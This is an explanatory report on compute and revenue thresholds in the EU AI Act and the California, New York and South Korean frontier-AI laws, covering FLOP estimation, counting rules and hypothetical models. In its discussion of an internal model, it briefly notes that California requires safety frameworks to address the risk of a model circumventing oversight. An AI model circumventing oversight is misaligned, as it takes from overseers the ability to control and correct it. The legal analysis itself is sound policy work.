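# Compute and revenue thresholds in frontier AI laws, and how a treaty threshold would fit them

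## The laws and the numbers they use

A compute threshold is an amount of computing work above which a law attaches a duty, a definition or a presumption to an AI model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all use compute thresholds to regulate the most powerful AI models. The EU threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations. The two American states set theirs at 10^26 and also use the developer's yearly revenue to decide who carries the heaviest duties.

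### FLOP and training compute

These numbers are measured in FLOPs, short for floating-point operations. The law firm Cravath (2026) describes a FLOP as a basic calculation between two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. "Floating-point" is the format computers usually use to store numbers with a fractional part. Training a model means repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numerical values that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes.

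Training compute is a total number of operations (FLOP), which is easy to confuse with a chip's speed because manufacturers rate chips in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres a few years ago. It can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^25 operations in one week would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips, and reaching 10^26 would take about 530,000. Real training runs need more, because chips never work at their full rated speed for long.

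The American threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the European threshold of 10^25. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark (2024), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of training a model at each threshold at 2024 prices. He assumed that a developer runs Nvidia's H100 chips at 40% of their rated speed and pays $2 per chip-hour, so 10^26 operations need about 34.7 million chip-hours, or $69 million. Adding 50% for bugs and failed runs brought his estimate to about $104 million at the American threshold and $10.4 million at the European one. Clark judged that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run at the time, while many had spent more than $10 million, and he predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected.

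### Three laws

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 to promote the use of AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties in that chapter have applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. The Commission supervises these duties through its AI Office. It was due to begin enforcing them in August 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

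The AI Act calls its category for the most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" required for this category if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The law aims to make developers disclose how they handle catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of certain kinds. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives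 the reports, and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the statute, opens with the legislature's reasons. One is to follow the frontier of AI research "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and both the compute threshold and the revenue test serve that aim.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, having already agreed on changes with the legislature. Her accompanying memorandum objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the amending bill on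 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the law close to California's, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it aims to provide transparency about catastrophic risk. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it.

The two states now share their main definitions. A frontier model is a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The table sets these triggers beside the European ones. The figure of 10^23 in its first row comes from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. The AI Act's own definition of a general-purpose model contains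 no number.

| Law and category | Training compute | Revenue or cost condition | What the law attaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose AI model | 10^23 FLOP, according to CSIS | None | Technical documentation; copyright policy |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | None | The duties above, plus notice to the Commission within two weeks, model evaluations, assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, reports of serious incidents, cybersecurity |
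| California SB 53: frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | None | Transparency report with each new frontier model; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; protection of whistleblowers |
| California SB 53: large frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | The duties above, plus a published safety framework that the developer must follow, summaries of its risk assessments, regular reports on risks from internal use; penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
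| New York RAISE Act: frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | None | Transparency report with each new frontier model; incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act: large frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | The duties above, plus framework, risk summaries and internal-use reports as in California, a disclosure statement renewed at least every two years, a share of the office's costs; penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

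None of the three laws has a cost condition today. Before the amendment, the version of New York's law that the legislature passed covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute.

### Why legislators count operations

Legislators worry about harm, but nobody can directly measure the harm a model will do. Legislators could have regulated by what a model can do, by how many people use it, or by an official's overall judgement. However, a developer can test a model's abilities only once the model exists and count its users only after release, and a judgement with many factors leaves companies unsure whether the law applies to them. Cravath makes this last point in arguing for bright lines, though it also warns that legislators should choose the metric carefully.

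Heim and Koessler made an early, systematic case for basing thresholds on training compute. Large training runs occupy tens of thousands of chips, so developers plan them in detail and can estimate the compute before training starts. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model. After training, the compute is easy to calculate, either from the model's design and the amount of training data or from records of how long the chips ran. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Using more compute also costs more, which keeps universities and small firms below the threshold.

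The central claim is that capability has risen with compute. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls as the compute that goes into it increases. Models with less error tend to perform better on practical tasks, and Heim and Koessler reason that more capable models can do more damage through misuse or failure. The link between compute and capability also makes the threshold hard to dodge. A developer could make a model score lower on a particular test without weakening it much, but cutting compute while keeping the same methods would make the model worse.

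The argument links compute to error, error to capability, and capability to risk, and Heim and Koessler concede that every link is imperfect. Capabilities sometimes seem to jump while error falls smoothly. Risk depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, and the number of operations measures neither. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", so they want it to serve as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination. Evaluations of the model should then determine which safeguards it needs. A regulator may require some precautions based on compute alone, but the developer should be able to drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. Other fields use the same two steps. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users must assess their systemic risks.

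The laws reflect the same preferences as this paper, but that doesn't show that legislators followed it, since the political agreement on the AI Act came first. Under the Act's Recital 111, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. California's SB 53 is an even closer match. When the state's Department of Technology advises on updating the definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

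Critics doubt that compute will remain a good proxy for risk. The think tank CERRE (2025) argues that the EU's compute thresholds depart from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technique over another, and may soon track risk poorly. The study by Erben and colleagues is more telling because Heim co-wrote it. It finds that the link between capability and compute in the main phase of training has weakened, partly because newer models gain ability from computation they perform while answering. The study still rates compute as the best proxy available before release, but it limits the threshold's purpose to identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time. This claim is weaker than saying that a model above some fixed number is dangerous, and the evidence supports it better.

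### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

The American threshold goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden issued in October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government when they were developing or planning to develop a model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

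Heim and Koessler describe these thresholds as designed to capture future models. As of July 2024, no company had officially reported a model above 10^26. The order's number was to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined technical conditions for the reporting duty, which the Secretary was then to update regularly. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but two state statutes, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, now use its number to define a frontier model. CSIS calls the number the reference point for most state bills on frontier AI, and the wording of the two statutes supports this, since both repeat the phrase quoted above from the order.

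The origin of the EU's 10^25 threshold is harder to document. ChatGPT appeared while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and legislators had to fit general-purpose models into a draft organised around uses. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes how the category of systemic risk emerged from the talks that ended in a political agreement on 8 December 2023. The agreement came weeks after Biden's order, and CSIS reports that EU negotiators used the order's threshold as a benchmark, but this does not explain why they set theirs at a tenth of it.

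EU lawmakers most likely chose the number to cover models that already existed. Heim and Koessler placed the frontier of mid-2024 between 10^25 and 10^26, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, among other models, above the EU threshold. The Act's definition of high impact capabilities fits this explanation, because it refers to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The Commission also reportedly said it picked the figure to capture the frontier models of the day, but this comes from a weak source, a garbled repost of a news story at techcom.pages.dev, *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. In the same story, the Commission denies that the negotiators discussed whether particular models such as GPT-4 would fall under the rule. Recital 111 describes the number as an "initial threshold" that is expected to change, but in April 2026 Bertuzzi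 reported that the Commission had not committed to an update.

### One treaty, several numbers

Suppose states agree on a treaty that requires each of them to license, declare or restrict AI development above a single number, the treaty threshold. If they set it at 10^25 operations, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the treaty and the EU's presumption, but California and New York do not treat it as a frontier model. If they set it at 10^26, the treaty starts where the American definitions start, and the EU still regulates models below the treaty threshold.

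Copying a threshold from an existing law would not settle what a treaty's threshold should be. The existing laws differ in their thresholds and in the duties they attach to them, which are mostly reporting, assessment and security duties. None requires a developer to obtain a licence before training. Heim and Koessler argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. On that reasoning, a threshold that suits a transparency report may be too low for a treaty that restricts development.

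## A presumption in Europe, a definition in the United States

The laws also differ in what happens when a model crosses the threshold. A provider can rebut the EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP by showing that it is wrong for its model, and the European Commission can also add models below that threshold. In California and New York, 10^26 operations is part of the definition of a frontier model, so whether a general model qualifies depends on whether it exceeds that number, regardless of how capable it is.

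### How the EU classifies a model

The AI Act's systemic-risk category contains only general-purpose AI models, so a provider first has to determine whether its model is general-purpose. The figure of 10^23 FLOP that CSIS reports for such models comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under these guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission calls this criterion indicative, and it allows exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train, because it performs one narrow task, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's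 Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Article 51 determines which of these models carry systemic risk. In the version of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Under the Act's definitions, on the Commission's *Article 3* page, the test is relative to the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission says in its guidelines that the threshold is not fixed and that it expects it to change as models improve.

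The article classifies models by capability. Its second paragraph adds a presumption for models above 10^25 FLOP, using compute as evidence of capability. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which reproduces part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It adds that people may better understand a model's full range of abilities once it is on the market.

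Taken literally, Article 51 also covers a model below 10^25 FLOP that matches the best models, even without a decision by the Commission. Its provider would owe the duties of the category but would not have to notify anyone. According to the European Commission, only two events currently trigger notification. The first is a model crossing 10^25 FLOP, and the second is a company modifying someone else's systemic-risk model with enough compute, a threshold the guidelines set at a third of the original model's training compute. The provider of a capable model below 10^25 FLOP is therefore likely to escape the duties in practice until the Commission acts.

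### Notice before training starts

The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Most providers should know before training begins that a model will cross it, because they plan their compute in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* notes.

The Commission's guidelines therefore tell providers to estimate total compute before the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period begins. If it doesn't, the provider must keep watching its actual and expected compute during training and all later development of the model. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how the provider reached it.

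This early duty is hard to reconcile with the Act's definitions. A provider is someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. On a literal reading, a company whose model is still in training is not yet a provider and does not yet have a general-purpose model. The Commission avoids this result by treating the start of the large pre-training run as the start of the model's lifecycle. Its reading makes sense for a company that plans to sell the model in Europe, but it is harder to apply to one that has not decided whether to release the model.

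### Contesting the presumption

The provider can attach arguments to its notification, but it bears the burden of proof. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the arguments must show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.

A provider's best option for contesting the presumption is usually to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. Because the test is relative, the provider has to compare its model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. The European Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model does not exist yet. It strongly advises providers to add other details that bear on capability, such as architecture, parameter count, training data and the tools the model will use. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also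 considers how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so the same benchmark forecasts should carry less weight at 9 × 10^25 than at 1.1 × 10^25.

A provider can instead concede that its model has the capabilities and argue that it still presents no systemic risk, but the Commission has left little room for this argument. It does not accept safeguards, existing or planned, as a reason to exclude a model. For example, a provider cannot leave the category because its model refuses requests for help with weapons. In the Commission's view, such a model still poses the risk, and the provider has to keep assessing it. The safeguards count towards the provider's duty to reduce the risk.

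A provider's duties continue while it contests the presumption. Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the case file. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the original information turns out to be seriously incomplete or wrong, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

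The procedure resembles the two-step filter that Heim and Koessler propose, but it is stricter because all the duties of the category apply while the Commission examines the model. A provider that expects a slow answer may decide that complying is easier than arguing.

### Designation below the number

The Commission can designate a model as presenting systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of experts that supports enforcement of the Act. It must consider the seven criteria of Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* gives in full:

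- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the data set
- the training compute, or stand-ins such as the estimated cost, time or energy consumption of training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- the model's reach in the EU's internal market
- the number of registered end-users

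The annex assigns no weights to its criteria, and Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment. The European Commission says on a question-and-answer page that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents.

For the criterion on reach, the annex presumes a high impact on the internal market once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption is weaker than the one at 10^25 FLOP because it settles only one of the seven criteria, so a modest model with 10,000 business users does not automatically enter the category.

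It is less clear whether reach alone could justify a designation. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that models may pose systemic risks because they are very capable or because they have a significant impact on the market "for other reasons", which suggests that reach alone could be enough. However, Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider whose model is widely used but lacks such capabilities could use that definition to challenge a designation.

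A designation under Annex XIII takes effect when the provider is told of it. After six months the provider can request a reassessment if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission can also designate a model above 10^25 FLOP whose provider failed to notify it. In that case the duties apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine.

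Article 52 requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission names no model on its page for the article, either as designated or as released from the category after a successful rebuttal.

### The American definitions

California's law has no counterpart to rebuttal or designation. Besides the 10^26 operations, the definition in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires only that the model be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A developer could dispute whether its model is general in this sense or took that many operations to train, but showing that the model performs badly would not exempt it. The same holds in New York, whose definition, as given by the insurance publisher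 IRMI, also includes the 10^26 operations.

No California official can extend the law to a capable model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the Department of Technology gives its advice on the definitions to the legislature. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need additional legislation. For now, the law encourages but does not require frontier developers to report safety incidents involving their other foundation models.

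The first version of New York's law applied to distilled models, which are smaller models that developers train to mimic a larger one, even if they fell below the compute threshold. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version leaves distilled models out of the definition.

In California, capability matters only after a developer has come under the law. A large frontier developer must describe in its safety framework how it defines dangerous capabilities, tests for them and responds to what it finds. A weak model trained with more than 10^26 operations should pass those tests without much trouble. If the developer's revenue is below $500 million, its transparency report need only give simple facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer.

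Under the American approach, covering a harmless model places little burden on its developer because the basic duties are light. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious, since correcting that error requires a new law. The EU can correct both kinds of error, but its approach gives developers below 10^25 less certainty and places a heavier burden on those above it.

### What sets each law in motion

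A company comes under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models when it places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, for payment or free of charge. An American developer becomes a provider when it lets European customers use its model over the internet or uploads it for download in Europe, and it must appoint a representative in the EU before it does so. For models placed on the market before 2 August 2025, the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply.

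The Commission also covers indirect supply. Suppose a developer sells its model to another company outside the EU, and that company builds it into a product for European customers. The developer is the provider of the model unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market. If it has, the company that sells the product becomes the provider.

California's statute applies once training begins. It covers a person who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and intends to use the necessary compute, so a company that starts a run planned for 2 × 10^26 operations appears to come under the law on the first day. Some duties depend on later events. The transparency report, for example, is due when the developer makes the model available to a third party, unless the sharing is mainly for development or evaluation.

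New York's position on unfinished training is less certain. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes a frontier developer as a person who "has trained" a frontier model, without mentioning training that has only begun. This may be a shortened version of the law's definition. If it is not, a developer in the middle of its first large training run would come under California's law before New York's.

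The two states' laws also differ in territorial reach. New York's applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState finds no such requirement in California's law and suggests that it could protect New York's law against challenges under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far a state may interfere with interstate trade. The requirement will rarely exclude a commercial model, since a product on sale throughout the United States will have users in New York. It matters more for models that a company uses only internally.

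New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, while California does not. The exemption probably changes little for now, because most universities cannot afford a training run at the threshold of 10^26 operations. The AI Act's definition instead excepts models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, whoever does the work.

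### A possible third type in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, may use compute in another way, as one of three conditions. It imposes safety duties on AI systems whose training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. The decree reportedly sets that level at 10^26 operations and adds two conditions: the system must use the most advanced technology, and its risks must have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

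If all of these conditions must hold, meeting the compute threshold is necessary for coverage but not sufficient. Korea could not cover an efficient model below the threshold, and neither can California or New York. A weak model above it would not be covered because it fails the other conditions, and its developer would not have to rebut a presumption. These conditions would therefore cover fewer models than an American definition with the same threshold. They would also be less predictable, because a developer can calculate its compute in advance but cannot be sure how an official will judge the risk.

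### Three invented models

Three hypothetical general-purpose models, all able to generate text, show how much these differences matter. The table assumes that their developers offer the first two to customers in the EU and the United States but do not release the third.

| Invented model | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model, 8 × 10^24 FLOP | No presumption, but the Commission can designate it | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |
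| Weak model, 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |
| Internal model, 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Uncertain | Frontier model | Frontier model if someone develops or operates it partly in New York |

Suppose the developer of the capable model used unusually good data and methods, so that the model performs as well as the best on the market. In Europe the developer owes the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, such as technical documentation. The Commission would still have to find out how capable the model is, perhaps from published benchmarks or an alert by the scientific panel, and then assess it under Annex XIII. Customers could be using the model for months before a designation takes effect, but the EU does have a way to act, which the two states lack. Even if the company were a frontier developer because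 of another model above 10^26, it would not owe a transparency report for this one.

The weak model's developer, by contrast, must notify the Commission, probably before training, and can submit forecasts showing that the model will lag far behind the leading ones. This argument has a fair chance of succeeding because the model is at only twice the threshold. Until the Commission accepts it, the developer must evaluate the model, assess its risks and secure it like any other model in the category. Developers of free and open-source models have another reason to contest the classification, because models with systemic risk lose the usual open-source exemptions from some documentation duties. The California and New York laws do not cover this model. If its developer had used ten times as much compute and obtained the same poor results, both states would treat it as a frontier model, and the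 developer could not contest this by showing that the model was weak.

The internal model's status is clearest under California's law. The developer became a frontier developer when it began training. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it makes the model available to others, but it must report critical safety incidents, and the state's reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. If it is a large frontier developer, its safety framework must also cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that the model circumvents oversight. Whether New York's law applies depends on where the company trains and uses the model. The law would not cover a model trained and used entirely in another state, but it might if a team of engineers used the model from an office in Manhattan.

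The AI Act is harder to apply to this model. A company that never places its model on the market is not a provider under Article 3. Recital 97, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, confirms that the duties do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". An EU recital can guide how an article is read but cannot create a duty that the article lacks, so the company has the better argument if its model is truly isolated.

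Few companies would spend so much on a model and then isolate it from the rest of their business. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model counts as on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties. A company that relies on the model to run a service for European customers would probably meet this condition. If it uses the model only to help build the next one, which it plans to sell in Europe later, it is unclear from the guidelines whether the first model counts.

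## What counts towards training compute

Even if the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, it would not necessarily cover the same models as California and New York, because the laws differ in which stages of a model's development they count. A developer might first have an older model write training material, known as synthetic data. Pre-training follows and usually takes most of the compute. The developer then fine-tunes the model on selected examples and improves it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. A model near the threshold can exceed it under a law that counts every stage but not under one that leaves a stage out.

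### Estimating the total

Developers can estimate the compute of a training run from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. They measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. If the model trains on the same text twice, the tokens in that text count twice.

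The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Running a finished model involves only the prediction, so it takes about 2 × P operations per token.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is almost four times the EU threshold but 38% of the American one. Erben and colleagues give the same figure for the model's pre-training. They estimate that fine-tuning added about 1%, but also cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's training compute on the stages after pre-training. The rules for counting compute from those later stages have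 therefore become more important.

The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so P should be the number of active parameters. A hypothetical model might have a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, and be trained on 15 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the American threshold. The correct estimate, which counts only the active ones, is 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below even the European threshold.

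Developers can also estimate training compute from hardware records by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the rated speed and the share of that speed the chips achieved. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B. Each chip is rated at about 989 trillion operations per second, so at 40% of that speed, together they would need about 68 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. One method could therefore put a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold, and the other at 1.3 × 10^25, above it. Erben and colleagues recommended that providers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean.

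The European Commission did not adopt this proposal in its guidelines. A provider may choose any method, as long as it believes its estimate is accurate within 30% and documents its assumptions. With this tolerance, a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

### The European count

The AI Act bases its threshold on the "cumulative" computation used for training. Under Recital 111, this includes computation used for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. In May 2026, the Commission's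 page for the guidelines still offered only the July 2025 version. The following division is based on the annex to the guidelines.

| Computation | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Anything that directly updates the model's parameters, such as pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
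| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Experiments that help only through what the staff learn from them | No |
| Training a parent model from which this one is distilled | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Generating synthetic data can add a great deal to the count. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, but must count the compute used to generate all 100. If the generating model and the model in training each have P parameters, each token the developer keeps takes about 20 × P operations to generate (ten tokens at 2 × P each) and only 6 × P to train on.

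The ratio can be far more extreme. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues report that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on the result. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, but developers of language models have begun to use similar methods.

The Commission exempts the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because providers may be unable to distinguish such data from other public data. A developer just above 10^25 FLOP could therefore lower its count by publishing the synthetic data it generated, though this would also give the data to its competitors.

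The exemption for parent models is more important. A developer that distils a large model into a smaller one must count the compute used to generate the large model's answers, unless those answers are public. It can leave out the compute used to train the large model, as the European Commission confirms in its FAQ. A distilled model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP therefore stays below the presumption even if its parent took 3 × 10^26, and the Commission would have to designate it for the systemic-risk rules to apply. The American count also leaves out the parent's training, now that New York has dropped its clause on distilled models.

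Erben and colleagues would count some of this compute differently. They would leave out synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models, although they acknowledge that Recital 111 names synthetic data. If a developer combined ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts, they would count only the largest, for a total of 10^25, because combining models adds less capability than the sum suggests. Under the Commission's rule, the total is 10^26.

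The European count also continues after release. The Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same pre-training run as one model, even if the provider sells them under different names, so each update adds to the total. Since Recital 111 refers to computation before deployment, a provider could argue that later training falls outside the count, but it would have to contest the Commission's guidelines. Compute that a model uses to answer customers does not count because it is not training.

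### A narrower count at 10^23

For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which indicates that a model is general-purpose, the Commission's guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Compute used to generate synthetic data therefore counts towards the 10^25 threshold but not the 10^23 one. The Commission's answers to common questions obscure this difference by describing both thresholds in terms of cumulative compute.

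The Commission derived the lower threshold from Recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. It first proposed 10^22 FLOP (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission explains that the 10^22 figure was based on models from academic groups and non-profit organisations, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

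The eight models in its revised sample took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens. Another with 600 million parameters is above the threshold because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. A single compute threshold can therefore exclude models that meet the recital's test of a billion parameters and include models that don't.

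### The American count

California counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a table for the Future of Privacy Forum, shows the same rule in the New York bill as it stood in January 2026. In both states, developers must therefore add up compute across the stages of training, much as in Europe.

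The American wording does not mention synthetic data. A developer could argue that generating data is preparation, like collecting text from the internet, rather than part of the training run. A regulator could reply that the listed stages are only examples of what counts. The developer's argument is stronger for data it generates before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts are part of training, so the compute spent on them should count under all three laws.

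It is also unclear when a modification is "material". The word suggests that small adjustments don't count, but a developer that makes many of them has no numerical threshold for judging them. The American definitions lack a list of exclusions like the Commission's, so a cautious developer would probably count some compute under California law that it could leave out under EU rules, such as the compute used to train an auxiliary model.

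The American laws count "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. Integers are whole numbers, and chips can process them faster than floating-point numbers, which can have a fractional part. Under the Commission's guidelines, all operations count equally regardless of floating-point precision, so a provider cannot shrink its total by using shorter floating-point numbers. This does not settle whether integer operations count.

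The question has little effect for now because developers mostly train in floating-point formats. It could matter more if they adopt designs such as BitNet, an experimental type of model that replaces most multiplications with simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such models. With that factor, Llama 3.1 405B would have counted as about 10^24 FLOP. But they derived the 0.16 from energy use, so it is a poor basis for a legal count of operations.

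### A model close to 10^26

Suppose a developer uses 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP to generate synthetic data that it does not publish, then 9 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train a model. It applies reinforcement learning before release and again for an update a few months later. The table gives the running totals in units of 10^25 FLOP, so a total above 10 exceeds the American threshold.

| Stage | Compute added | EU count | American count without synthetic data |
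|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pre-training | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Reinforcement learning before release | 0.7 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| Reinforcement learning after release | 0.5 | 10.7 | 10.2 |

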